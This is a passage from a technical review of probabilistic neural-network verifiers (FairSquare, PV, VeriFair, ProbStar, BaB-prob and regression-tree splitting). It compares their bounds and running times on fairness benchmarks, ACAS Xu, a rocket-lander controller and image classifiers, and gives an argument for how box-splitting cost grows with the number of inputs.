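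The completeness theorem for PV excludes this case, and Boetius and colleagues again suggest tightening the requirement by a small margin. But tightening can change the answer. Boxes of side 1/64 give the interval [0.7410, 0.7591], which refutes a tightened threshold of 0.76 even though the original claim is true. Loosening the threshold to 0.74 gives a proof, but of a slightly weaker claim. Splitting on neurons would settle the original claim, since it gives both acceptance rates exactly.

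The theorem also assumes that each of the four functions equals zero with probability zero. Demographic parity, as formulated in the January 2025 version of the paper, breaks this assumption because −xₐ is exactly 0 for every disadvantaged applicant. The loop still settles these cells if it computes the lower bound as exactly 0. Replacing −xₐ with 1/2 − xₐ, and using xₐ − 1/2 for the other group, removes the reliance on exact arithmetic without changing the events.

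### FairSquare

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) describes FairSquare, which verifies the fairness of decision-making programs, including small neural networks. The user supplies the program and a population model, which is a short program that generates random applicants. FairSquare translates both into a logical formula φ that holds for, say, all advantaged applicants whom the program accepts. The probability of φ is the volume of the region where φ holds, weighted by the density of the inputs.

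To bound that volume, FairSquare uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which finds numbers that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist. It uses the solver to find the corners l and u of a box such that φ holds at every point between them. If φ is "x ≥ y and y ≥ 0", for example, a box lies inside the region exactly when its smallest x is at least its largest y and its smallest y is at least 0. FairSquare adds the box's probability to a lower bound. It then requires later boxes to lie entirely to one side of this box along at least one input, so that no boxes overlap. The same procedure on the negation of φ gives an upper bound.

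The solver may return boxes that consist of a single point or lie where there are almost no applicants. Albarghouthi and colleagues therefore approximate each input's density by a step function. The area under a step function is simple enough to include in the formula, so they can require each side of the box to cover at least a set area. Whenever the solver finds no such box, they lower the required area by a constant factor. A poor step function slows the search but does not make the bounds wrong.

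The FairSquare paper uses the example of a hiring program whose only inputs are years of experience and the rank of the applicant's college. In the population model, members of a minority attend colleges ranked five places lower. FairSquare lowered the upper bound on the ratio of hiring rates to below 0.9, which refuted fairness at that threshold. After the program was changed to give experience five times as much weight, FairSquare proved that the ratio exceeds 0.9.

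*Fairness as a Program Property* (2016), an earlier paper on the tool, points out that the boxes can serve as a certificate. Anyone can recompute their volumes and check that they lie in the right region. PV would have to store its settled cells to provide such a certificate.

### Bound propagation instead of a solver

FairSquare and PV both add up the probabilities of disjoint boxes, but they find the boxes differently. FairSquare's solver can place a box anywhere, and every box it returns is settled. But each search takes a lot of computation, and the formula it must solve grows with every box found. PV makes simple cuts and spends some of its time on cells it cannot yet settle, but checking a batch of cells takes little computation.

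Boetius and colleagues compared the tools on FairSquare's benchmark. Its networks use age, years of education and, in the largest network, capital gains to predict whether a person has a high salary. The fairness threshold is 0.85, and the groups are defined by sex. Half of the 18 problems concern demographic parity, and the other half apply the same ratio only to people aged at least 18. Two of the three input distributions are Bayesian networks, and one of these also caps years of education at the person's age. PV handles the cap with an extra layer that computes the minimum of the two.

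The table gives the running times in seconds for demographic parity, on the same ten-year-old processor without a graphics card.

| Network | Input distribution | PV | FairSquare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 1 neuron | independent | 2 | 2 |
| | Bayesian network | 4 | 76 |
| | Bayesian network with cap | 5 | 51 |
| 2 inputs, 2 neurons | independent | 2 | 4 |
| | Bayesian network | 4 | 33 |
| | Bayesian network with cap | 6 | 59 |
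| 3 inputs, 2 neurons | independent | 2 | 451 |
| | Bayesian network | 4 | over 900 |
| | Bayesian network with cap | 5 | over 900 |

PV solved four more of the 18 problems than FairSquare within the 15-minute limit. On the 14 that both solved, the median time was 4 seconds for PV and 44 for FairSquare, and the longest times were 17 and 657 seconds. The third input made FairSquare about a hundred times slower on the independent distribution but did not change PV's time. The networks are tiny, so the benchmark shows little about how either tool would handle a network of practical size.

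A proof of fairness applies only to the population model it assumes. Both tools judged a network fair whenever they could reach a verdict, but the input distributions gave positive probability to impossible people, such as those with a negative age. When Boetius and colleagues cut the distributions down to realistic ranges, the three-input network failed demographic parity under both Bayesian networks. It also failed the version restricted to adults under one Bayesian network. Under the other, PV could not decide that version within 15 minutes, although it had needed only 56 seconds with the original distributions. Boetius and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a complicated decision boundary in a region that the narrower ranges make much more probable.

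### Sampling and reachable sets

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VeriFair, a tool that samples random applicants instead of dividing the input space into boxes. It keeps sampling until it can decide whether the model is fair, using concentration inequalities that remain valid when the sample size depends on the data. The result is only probably sound, but the user can make the error probability extremely small. The paper applies VeriFair to a recurrent neural network more than five orders of magnitude larger than the largest network verified before.

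In the loan example, by Hoeffding's inequality, about 5,900 applicants from each group are typically enough to refute a threshold of 0.8 with 99.9% confidence. If one can only sample from the whole population and a group makes up 1% of it, collecting that many members of the group takes about 590,000 draws.

*Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness* (2023) estimates the ratio instead of testing it against a threshold. On FairSquare's hiring example, it also found the original program unfair and the revised one fair, but its sampling-based integrator gives no statistical guarantee on the error.

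Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, use star sets to divide the inputs into polytopes, so that the network makes the same decision throughout each polytope. Integrating the input density over polytopes was too slow beyond two dimensions, so they lay a grid over the input space and multiply the volume of each polytope's overlap with each grid region by the density there. The result is an approximation, but using the smallest and largest density in each grid region would give guaranteed bounds. The grid also limits the method to a few continuous inputs, since 11 inputs with 10 intervals each already produce 10¹¹ regions.

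Their measures of fairness are differences, not ratios. One counts the applicants whose decision would change if only their group changed. Another, net preference, is the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates under the same acceptance rule. In the loan example, the first measure is 0 because the network does not use group membership, while the net preference is 11/12 − 11/16, or about 0.23. A network can therefore be perfectly fair by the first measure and still fail demographic parity.

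## Measured tightness on networks with few inputs

Most published measurements of these verifiers use ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that together form a collision avoidance system for crewless aircraft. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the two speeds. The network scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. One of the five is "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft need not turn.

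The usual test is property 2, from the paper that introduced Reluplex. It requires that when the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" never receives the highest score, which would rank it as the worst option.

### Property 2 with uniform inputs

Boetius and colleagues ran ProbabilityBounds on three ACAS Xu networks and compared it with two tools by Marzari and colleagues. ProVe_SLR computes the violation rate exactly, and ε-ProVe labels cells by sampling. The table gives violation rates in percent, from the January 2025 version of the paper.

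| Network | After 10 s | After 1 min | After 1 h | ProVe_SLR | ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17 to 2.92 | 0.61 to 2.26 | 1.12 to 1.75 | 1.43 (8 h 46 min) | at most 3.61 (65 s) |
| N4,9 | 0.00 to 3.31 | 0.00 to 1.55 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0.15 (12 h 21 min) | at most 0.73 (20 s) |
| N5,8 | 0.90 to 4.13 | 1.55 to 3.10 | 1.97 to 2.57 | 2.20 (4 h 35 min) | at most 4.52 (57 s) |

The bounds in the three interval columns are guaranteed, apart from rounding errors. ProVe_SLR's single figure is exact only for a finite grid of inputs. The ε-ProVe column gives an upper bound with 99.9% confidence. Because it gives no lower bound, it cannot show that a network ever violates the property.

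All nine intervals contain ProVe_SLR's rate, which is good evidence that neither program has a gross error.

The times come from different machines. Boetius and colleagues ran their own program and ε-ProVe on a desktop with an Intel i7-4820K processor and no graphics card. They judged that ProVe_SLR would take too much computation to rerun, so they copied its times from Marzari and colleagues, who had more powerful hardware. ProVe_SLR would therefore take longer on the desktop. The two programs also produce different outputs, so an hour for an interval 0.6 percentage points wide is not directly comparable with nine hours for a single number.

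Narrowing the interval further would take much longer. On N4,3, going from one minute to one hour cut the width from 1.65 to 0.63 points, a factor of 2.6 for 60 times the computing time. At that pace, each further halving would take about 19 times as long, and an interval a tenth as wide as the one-hour result would take about two years. This extrapolation is rough because it uses only two measurements, and N4,9 narrowed faster, by a factor of 7.4. Still, running ProbabilityBounds overnight is unlikely to give the rate to two decimals.

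The remaining width matters more when the violation rate is lower. After an hour, N4,9 has the narrowest interval, but its upper bound is 3.6 times its lower bound, compared with 1.6 times for N4,3.

The comparison with ε-ProVe is closer. After 10 seconds, ProbabilityBounds had a lower upper bound than ε-ProVe on N4,3 and N5,8. On N4,9, its bound after a minute was looser than ε-ProVe's after 20 seconds. ProbabilityBounds looks somewhat better on these three networks than on a larger set of 36 cases, where it gave a tighter bound in less time in only 13. This isn't a general speed advantage, but it is a respectable result because ProbabilityBounds's bounds hold with certainty, which is worth more than ε-ProVe's 99.9% confidence.

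Plain random sampling is a stronger baseline than ε-ProVe. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 7,300 random inputs would typically give an upper bound of 3.61% on N4,3 at the same confidence. A million inputs would estimate the violation rate to within 0.2 percentage points, a narrower range than ProbabilityBounds reached in an hour, though only ProbabilityBounds's range is certain to contain the true rate.

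### Robustness with two varying inputs

Boetius and colleagues also repeated a study in which Converse and colleagues used SpaceScanner to measure how stable the decisions of network N1,1 are. The study takes 25 reference inputs, five for each advisory, and lets the network's first two inputs vary by at most 5% of their full range. Bounding the probability of each of the five advisories around each reference input gives 125 problems.

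| | ProbabilityBounds | SpaceScanner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per problem | 21 s | 33 min |
| Median | 6 s | |
| Maximum | 209 s | |

These problems are easy for box splitting because only two of the five inputs vary. The initial cell is a small rectangle, and the boundary between two advisories is a curve through it. If each side is cut into 64 parts, a simple curve crosses roughly 64 of the 4,096 pieces, and only those can remain undecided if the bounds are tight. If all five inputs varied, the same resolution would produce about a billion boxes, and the boundary would cross roughly 17 million of them. Fixing inputs also narrows the preactivation ranges, so fewer ReLU units are unstable.

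SpaceScanner's code is not public, so its time is taken from Converse and colleagues, who again used better hardware. The reference inputs also differ, because the training data for ACAS Xu is not available and Boetius and colleagues drew theirs at random. The factor of 94 between the two means is therefore imprecise. But the slowest of the 125 problems took about a tenth of SpaceScanner's mean time on a weaker machine, and different reference inputs are unlikely to explain such a gap. The abstract of the version published at ICML 2025 reports a reduction in running time from tens of minutes to tens of seconds on Boetius and colleagues' benchmarks, which matches this study.

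### ACAS Xu with Gaussian inputs

Li and colleagues test nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian instead of uniform inputs. Their April 2026 preprint does not state the means and covariances. They compare their regression-tree method with ProbStar, which splits sets on neurons, and with a loop that halves the longest side of each cell.

Li and colleagues stopped once no undecided cell had a probability above 10⁻⁵, so the user does not set the final width, which depends on the run. ProbStar also dropped branches below this cutoff.

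The table shows their results converted to violation probabilities, in percent. The times are for parallel runs, on a graphics card for Li and colleagues and on a processor for ProbStar.

| Network | Li and colleagues | Time | ProbStar | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.00 to 1.53 | 47 s | 0.28 to 6.63 | 316 s |
| 2-2 | 0.84 to 7.59 | 241 s | 1.96 to 10.75 | 430 s |
| 2-9 | 0.01 to 4.60 | 249 s | 0.03 to 12.04 | 747 s |
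| 3-1 | 2.79 to 7.67 | 190 s | 3.05 to 8.61 | 274 s |
| 3-6 | 1.78 to 8.50 | 360 s | 2.08 to 12.03 | 577 s |
| 3-7 | 0.01 to 7.64 | 386 s | 0.23 to 8.84 | 465 s |
| 4-1 | 0.00 to 3.83 | 155 s | 0.10 to 8.50 | 347 s |
| 4-7 | 2.07 to 8.66 | 382 s | 2.08 to 12.15 | 436 s |
| 5-3 | 0.00 to 2.66 | 81 s | 0.00 to 4.60 | 145 s |

Li and colleagues' intervals are narrower on every network because their upper bounds are lower, and their runs took less time. ProbStar has the higher lower bound on eight of the nine networks, so it is better at proving that violations exist. Combining the two results for network 2-2 would place p between 1.96% and 7.59%, although ProbStar's Gaussian integrals are numerical estimates and their errors would carry over to the combined interval.

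On network 1-6, the interval is 4.2 times narrower than ProbStar's. On the other eight networks, it is 1.1 to 2.6 times narrower. Those eight are the better guide to the method's tightness, because Li and colleagues tuned it on network 1-6 by trying 250 combinations of settings.

Li and colleagues list both parallel and non-parallel times for ProbStar, but one column was probably calculated from the other. On all nine networks, the non-parallel time is 8.996 times the parallel one, to four digits. Measured times would be unlikely to give such a constant ratio, and the ratios for Li and colleagues' own method range from 2.7 to 5.7.

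Li and colleagues may also have tested a different property from Boetius and colleagues. Li and colleagues describe a violation of property 2 as clear of conflict having the *lowest* score, meaning the network recommends it. One would expect that advice most of the time for a distant, slow intruder, so violation probabilities below 9% fit the property's original wording better. The description is probably a slip, but as written it refers to a different event.

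### The rocket lander

The second benchmark is a controller that lands a rocket stage on a platform at sea. It has nine inputs (position, velocities, tilt, rotation and the previous control actions) and five hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons. Both properties require the controller to respond with the main engine's angle or the side thrusters when the rocket leans 6 to 20 degrees to one side, is rotating further that way, and has had earlier thrust in the corresponding direction. Li and colleagues took the networks from the work on ProbStar and raised the cutoff for leftover cells and branches to 10⁻³.

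| Network and property | Undecided mass, Li and colleagues | Undecided mass, ProbStar | Time, Li and colleagues | Time, ProbStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 0, property 1 | 0.652 | 0.715 | 34 s | 141 s |
| Network 0, property 2 | 0.265 | 0.832 | 24 s | 225 s |
| Network 1, property 1 | 0.231 | 0.554 | 19 s | 225 s |
| Network 1, property 2 | 0.079 | 0.357 | 13 s | 117 s |

The regression trees win clearly on three of the four problems. (The two ProbStar times of 225 seconds agree to the millisecond in the preprint, although the non-parallel times for the same problems differ by more than two minutes, so one of them may be a copying error.)

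Neither tool bounds p tightly for network 0 under property 1. An interval 0.65 wide excludes only about a third of the possible values of p. By comparison, testing 10,000 random inputs would estimate p to within 0.02 with 99.9% confidence. A smaller cutoff would narrow the guaranteed intervals but require many more cells.

### The claim of a tenfold speed-up

Li and colleagues claim a speed-up of up to 10 times over basic branch and bound. They tested this on networks with tanh activations that they trained to imitate the ACAS Xu networks (distillation). Both methods ran in parallel with a cutoff of 10⁻⁵ and a limit of 1,800 seconds.

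| Network | Undecided mass, regression trees | Undecided mass, longest edge | Time, regression trees | Time, longest edge | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 0.018 | 0.060 | 264 s | limit | over 6.8 |
| 2-2 | 0.018 | 0.038 | 142 s | limit | over 12.6 |
| 2-9 | 0.049 | 0.110 | 687 s | limit | over 2.6 |
| 3-1 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 68 s | 1,413 s | 20.8 |
| 3-6 | 0.068 | 0.226 | 1,189 s | limit | over 1.5 |
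| 3-7 | 0.078 | 0.232 | 1,339 s | limit | over 1.3 |
| 4-1 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 60 s | 1,020 s | 17.1 |
| 4-7 | 0.022 | 0.101 | 397 s | limit | over 4.5 |
| 5-3 | 0.018 | 0.111 | 303 s | limit | over 5.9 |

The claim is too modest for this baseline, since the speed-up was more than 17-fold on both networks where the longest-edge loop finished. The same baseline ran out of time after two hours on all nine of the original ReLU networks. The preprint reports no intervals for those runs, although a loop of this kind has a valid interval whenever it stops.

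The baseline is the weak point of the comparison. Li and colleagues attribute the baseline to Boetius and colleagues, but PV's main experiments choose cuts with BaBSB, which did far better than the longest-edge rule on the FairSquare problems.

The longest-edge rule does much better in Li and colleagues' ablation study, which switches off parts of their own method. With their program using longest-edge cuts throughout, the average undecided mass on ACAS Xu was 0.065 after 279 seconds. Adding regression-tree cuts after an initial longest-edge phase reduced this to 0.034 in 212 seconds. This is the fairest comparison of the two rules because the rest of the program stays the same. Li and colleagues do not examine why a separate longest-edge loop could not finish in two hours. One possible reason for the difference is that the tree-based program bounds up to 32 pieces in each step. The ablation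 study may also cover a different selection of networks from the nine above. It doesn't list its networks, and its average for the main experiment's settings is 0.037, compared with 0.050 for those nine.

The best way to combine the two rules depends on the benchmark. On ACAS Xu, using regression-tree cuts from the start left 0.061 undecided, almost as much as longest-edge cuts alone. On the rocket lander, it left 0.247, while every setting that began with longest-edge cuts left 0.919. Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of inputs. In their explanation, cutting the longest sides first quickly produces well-shaped cells with the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but with the rocket lander's nine it uses up cuts without getting near the safety boundary.

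In the abstract of the version published at UAI in August 2026, Li and colleagues call their result a clear improvement over the state of the art. That holds against ProbStar, with the reservations about its times. The published results don't show whether it holds against PV as its developers run it, because the two papers use different input distributions. PV's intervals on N4,3, N4,9 and N5,8 were about 1.6 points wide after one minute on an old desktop processor. Li and colleagues' intervals on their nine ReLU networks were 1.5 to 7.6 points wide after one to six minutes with a modern graphics card. The problems may differ in difficulty, so this does not show that PV is faster, but it does mean that an advantage over PV can't be assumed. A fair test would run BaBSB and the regression trees on the same networks and distributions until both reach the same undecided mass.

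## How cost grows with the number of inputs

On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, the interval for p was only 2.6 to 7.4 times narrower after an hour of computing than after a minute. Much of the undecided mass lies along the boundary between safe and violating inputs, and the number of boxes needed to cover that boundary grows quickly with the number of inputs. The geometry of the boundary gives a rough estimate of how hard the problem is for ordinary networks, while the #P-completeness of exact counting shows only that some networks are hard.

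### The boundary argument

Suppose the n inputs are uniform on the unit cube and the loop has cut the undecided cells down to cubes of side w. The lower and upper bounds on f then differ by at most Lw on each cube, for some constant L (4 in the running example), so, as before, |f| is at most Lw everywhere inside an undecided cube.

Suppose also that the inputs with |f| ≤ t have a total probability of at most Kt, for some constant K. The undecided mass W is then at most KLw. Each cube has volume wⁿ, so the number of undecided cubes is at most

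$$\frac{KLw}{w^n} = KL\,w^{-(n-1)}.$$

The loop also had to bound larger cubes on the way. With two or more inputs, the limit on their number shrinks by a factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹ each time the side doubles, so adding them all up changes only the constant. The number N of bounded cells is therefore roughly proportional to w^(−(n−1)), while W is proportional to w. Eliminating w gives

$$W \approx C\,N^{-1/(n-1)}.$$

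| Inputs n | Exponent 1/(n−1) | Extra cells to halve the gap | Extra cells to cut the gap to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 5 | 0.25 | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| 9 | 0.125 | 256 times | 10⁸ times |
| 30 | 0.034 | 2²⁹, or 540 million times | 10²⁹ times |

With a single input, the boundary consists of isolated points. Each cut then halves the undecided mass around a point, so the gap shrinks exponentially with the number of cuts.

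The estimate assumes that the input density is bounded, the bounds tighten in proportion to the cell width, the cells stay close to cubes, and K is finite. K is not finite if f is exactly zero over a whole region. The constant C also grows with n, because halving every side of a cube produces 2ⁿ smaller ones.

The running example has two inputs, so doubling the number of cells should halve the undecided mass. The table counts only square cells. An upper bound of exactly 0 again counts as proof of a violation.

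| Side of the smallest cells | Cells bounded so far | Undecided cells | Undecided mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 29 | 6 | 0.094 |
| 1/16 | 53 | 10 | 0.039 |
| 1/32 | 93 | 18 | 0.018 |
| 1/64 | 165 | 34 | 0.0083 |

In the last step, using 1.8 times as many cells cut the undecided mass by a factor of 2.1. The constants in the argument are pessimistic, though. Here K is about 1.5, so the limit KLw is about 6w, while the true undecided mass approaches w/2.

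### Why better cuts do not change the rate

A better splitting rule can improve the constant, but no partition into boxes can improve the exponent when the boundary is flat and slanted. Let the boundary be a·x = t, where no entry of a is zero, and let A be its area inside the cube. Suppose N boxes with volumes v₁, …, v_N cover this part of the boundary.

Consider the piece of the boundary inside box i, and project it along the box's longest side. The projection fits inside a face of area vᵢ divided by the length of that side, which is at least vᵢ^(1/n). The piece therefore has an area of at most c·vᵢ^((n−1)/n), where c depends only on the slant. Adding up the pieces gives

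$$A \;\le\; c\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i^{(n-1)/n} \;\le\; c\,N^{1/n}\,W^{(n-1)/n},$$

because for a fixed total volume W the sum is largest when all the boxes have the same volume. Solving for W gives

$$W \;\ge\; (A/c)^{n/(n-1)}\,N^{-1/(n-1)}.$$

No bounding method can settle a box that the boundary cuts through, so this limit holds even for perfect bounds.

With many inputs, the loop may never reach the stage where the rate applies. One example is the function f = x₁ + … + x₃₀ − 15 on the unit cube. Cutting every input once gives about a billion boxes, and all but two of them contain both safe and violating inputs. Cutting every input into eight parts gives about 10²⁷ boxes and still leaves roughly 77% of the probability undecided. But f is linear, so a method that works with half-spaces finds p = 1/2 without any cuts.

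### A check against the ACAS Xu results

The published intervals for ACAS Xu allow a rough test. Boetius and colleagues do not fit a rate, so the exponents below were calculated for this report from their figures, assuming that the program bounds the same number of cells per second throughout. If the width of the interval falls as time to the power −s, then s is the logarithm of the ratio of the earlier width to the later one, divided by the logarithm of 60, the ratio of the two times.

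| Network | Width after 1 minute | Width after 1 hour | Exponent s | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 1.65 points | 0.63 points | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| N4,9 | 1.55 points | 0.21 points | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| N5,8 | 1.55 points | 0.60 points | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Two of the three exponents agree closely with the prediction. The exponent for N4,9 is 0.49, which one would expect with three inputs. Perhaps only some of the five inputs matter near that network's boundary, but two measurements per network are not enough to show this.

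The same paper gives intervals for many more networks after 10 and 60 seconds. For the 31 networks from N2,1 to N5,4, the exponents over this shorter period range from 0.09 to 0.69, with a median of 0.31. A faster start makes sense because the first cuts remove large cells far from the boundary. The three highest exponents belong to N3,2, N3,3 and N5,3, where the sampling tool ε-ProVe found no violations. This also fits the argument, because if the domain contains no boundary, cells stay undecided only where the bounds are loose.

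The prediction is therefore a fair guide to the order of magnitude at five inputs, but not to the behavior of an individual network.

### What can beat the rate

If f depends on only k of the n inputs and the loop never cuts the others, the exponent is 1/(k−1). An input with a small effect also needs fewer cuts than the rest. BaBSB can use this, but the longest-edge rule can't. BaBSB's scoring takes 1,568 interval runs per cell for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, which is small compared with a factor of 2ⁿ⁻¹.

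A concentrated input distribution helps if it puts little probability near the boundary, which makes K small. In the running example, suppose the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.05. The nearest part of the boundary is then five standard deviations from the mean, and a box that stops just short of it leaves out about a millionth of the probability. Concentration can also hurt, as it did in the FairSquare problem that PV could no longer solve in time once the input ranges were realistic.

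Boundaries parallel to an axis take almost no work. In the running example, part of the boundary is the line x₁ = 0.75, and one cut along it settles everything to its right. The two diagonal parts account for nearly all the remaining cells. A rule such as "reject applicants under 18" has an axis-parallel boundary, but a trained network that weighs several inputs against each other usually does not.

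Partial credit improves the exponent itself. Suppose the loop counts the settled part of each undecided cell, as the polytopes of Zhang and colleagues do. If no ReLU unit changes sign inside a cell, the linear bounds are exact there, and partial credit settles the whole cell. Only cells that contain both the boundary and a kink stay partly undecided. Their number grows as w^(−(n−2)) and their total probability shrinks as w², so

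$$W \approx C\,N^{-2/(n-2)}.$$

For five inputs, halving the gap would then take about 2.8 times as many cells instead of 16 times. This estimate assumes small cells and has not been tested. In a network with 300 units, cells may need to be very small before most contain no kink. The loop must also compute the volume of a slanted piece for each cell, which is feasible only with few inputs.

Random sampling with N samples has an error proportional to N^(−1/2), whatever the number of inputs. Box splitting converges faster than this with two inputs, at the same rate with three and more slowly with four or more, although its bounds are certain. Sampling only within the undecided cells multiplies the two errors. With N cells and N samples, the error for five inputs falls as N^(−3/4), compared with N^(−1/4) for the cells alone. For 30 inputs it falls as N^(−0.53), barely faster than with plain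 sampling.

### Census data with up to eight variables

Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark, MiniACSIncome, to test how many inputs their verifier PV can handle. It uses about 100,000 records from the 2018 US census survey, and the networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The smallest problem has one variable, sex. The larger problems add class of work, education, weekly hours, marital status, race, relationship to the householder and age, in that order. Each network has one layer of ten neurons. The input distribution is a Bayesian network fitted to the data, and the property is demographic parity between the sexes.

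All the variables are discrete, so enumeration, which runs the network on every possible input, can also solve each problem. The number of inputs grows from 2 with one variable to 38,000 with four and 2.4 billion with eight. Enumeration was faster than PV with up to three variables, when all the inputs fit into one batch, and slower with more. On a desktop computer without a graphics card, PV solved every problem with up to seven variables in less than 30 minutes, but it did not solve the eight-variable problem within an hour.

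PV handled these problems well given the number of input combinations, but enumerating all 2.4 billion is more feasible than that number suggests. One run of a ten-neuron network with 100 input columns takes about 1,000 multiplications, so all the runs would take about 2.4 trillion. A modern graphics card can do that many in seconds if the program supplies the inputs fast enough.

Boetius and colleagues also varied the size of the network in the four-variable problem, up to one layer of 10,000 neurons or ten layers of ten neurons. PV's running time hardly changed. This surprised them because a larger network can have a more complicated decision boundary. They note that the larger networks predicted income no better on this dataset, so their boundaries may have been no more complicated.

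The discrete inputs also limit what the test can show. With 38,000 possible inputs, the loop can create at most about 76,000 cells with positive probability before it has isolated every input, however complicated the boundary becomes. With continuous inputs there is no such limit, and the effect of network size is still largely unmeasured.

### Images and other inputs with many dimensions

Wang and Tsiotras's method, BaB-prob, splits on the signs of neurons. Its cells therefore need not be boxes, so the boundary argument does not apply. The amount of computation it needs depends on how many ReLU units are unstable. Wang and Tsiotras compared the two versions of BaB-prob with PV and PROVEN.

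The test for each image classifier used 30 correctly classified images, with Gaussian noise added to each. The tools had 120 seconds to decide whether the correct class beat one randomly chosen other class with probability at least 95%. The program ran on a modern graphics card. MNIST images have 784 inputs and CIFAR-10 images have 3,072. The table gives the success rate, meaning the percentage of cases decided in time, for a selection of the networks.

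| Network | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob-ordered | BaBSR-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 2 layers of 256 | 70 | 33 | 100 | 100 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 10 layers of 256 | 17 | 17 | 97 | 63 |
| MNIST, fully connected, 10 layers of 1,024 | 7 | 7 | 57 | 20 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 2 layers, 64 channels | 37 | 0 | 47 | 57 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 10 layers of 1,024 | 50 | 43 | 100 | 83 |
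| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 2 layers, 32 channels | 87 | 20 | 93 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 4 layers, 32 channels | 3 | 0 | 13 | 33 |

PV never beat PROVEN on these images, and its running times explain why. On the MNIST network with ten layers of 256 neurons, PV solved 5 of the 30 problems and took 100.01 seconds on average. The 25 failures, at 120 seconds each, account for 100 seconds of that average, so the five solved problems took well under a second in total. By the same calculation, PV solved problems on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 network in the comparison either almost immediately or not at all. Cutting each of the 784 inputs of an MNIST image just once would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, and PV could cut only a few inputs within two minutes.

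BaB-prob does much better, but its success rate falls as the networks grow. On CIFAR-10, all four methods had their lowest success rates on the last network in the table, a convolutional one, where the best method solved a third of the problems. The ordered version does better on fully connected networks and BaBSR-prob does better on nearly all the convolutional ones, which matches the comparison of their split counts. Wang and Tsiotras saw the same pattern on randomly initialized networks of various sizes. They also tried a verifier based on semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization, but it ran out of memory on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 problem.

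The noise in the CIFAR-10 tests is even smaller than in the MNIST tests, with a standard deviation of about 0.00017 per input. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is more than 20 times larger than this. Larger noise would make more neurons unstable, so we can infer little from the success rates about noise that a person could see.

### Where the two kinds of splitting cross over

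Wang and Tsiotras also used benchmarks from the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. They picked one input region and one output condition at random from each original problem and scaled the Gaussian noise to fit the region. The table gives success rates in percent, ordered by the number of inputs.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob-ordered | BaBSR-prob |
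|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 0 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| linearizenn | 4 | 20 | 100 | 95 | 82 |
| acasxu | 5 | 10 | 92 | 48 | 48 |
| safenlp | 30 | 35 | 42 | 99 | 99.8 |
| collins_rul_cnn (convolutional) | 400–800 | 92 | 94 | 95 | 97 |
| cora | 784–3,072 | 19 | 17 | 59 | 34 |
| relusplitter, MNIST | 784 | 19 | 19 | 100 | 96 |
| relusplitter, CIFAR-10 (convolutional) | 3,072 | 77 | 47 | 80 | 93 |
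| cifar100 (partly convolutional) | 3,072 | 49 | 7 | 52 | 57 |

PV solved almost twice as many problems as BaB-prob on ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but fewer than half as many on safenlp, which has 30. Splitting helps PV on ACAS Xu, where each solved problem took about 6.5 seconds on average.

Cersyve is an exception. Its networks have only two to five inputs, yet BaB-prob solved every problem, while PV solved 91.67%. The difference may be a single problem, since one failure in 12 would give PV's rate. Problems with many inputs are not always hard. Even PROVEN, which does no splitting, solved 92% of the collins_rul_cnn benchmark.

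The comparison is not entirely fair to PV. In its developers' tests, PV gained much of its speed by bounding many cells at once, but here it ran with a batch size of 8 on most of these benchmarks and 4 on the image classifiers. A larger batch would probably widen PV's lead on ACAS Xu and might help on safenlp. It would help little with 784 inputs, where even a thousandfold increase in speed allows only about ten more generations of cuts. PV's results are also certain, apart from rounding errors, while BaB-prob estimated its probabilities by sampling.

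Wang and Tsiotras left out networks too large for the graphics card's memory and benchmarks with layers that their program does not support. For cifar100 they ran only the medium-sized networks, and doubled the noise because the original problems were too easy to be informative.

These results place the crossover somewhere between 5 and 30 inputs. Li and colleagues' regression trees left between 8% and 65% of the probability undecided on the nine-input rocket lander problem, which suggests that box splitting already works poorly at that size. BaB-prob has no published result on that problem, and the competition benchmarks have nothing between 5 and 30 inputs.

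### Rare violations

The undecided mass is an additive error. An interval from 0 to 0.5% can show that a network fails on fewer than 1% of its inputs, but not that failures are rarer than one in a million. Bounding a small p to within a factor of two requires an undecided mass about as small as p.

After 60 seconds of box splitting, Boetius and colleagues have upper bounds between 0.54% and 1.37% for the ACAS Xu networks N3,2, N3,3, N4,2 and N5,3, and all four lower bounds are 0.00%. ε-ProVe, which samples random inputs, reports an upper bound of 0.00% for each network after one second, which is lower than its guarantee justifies. Its developers use 3,500 random inputs per cell, and if none of them violates the property, the upper bound is 0.2% with 99.9% confidence. A second of sampling can therefore give a lower upper bound than a minute of box splitting, but the bound from sampling is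 not certain.

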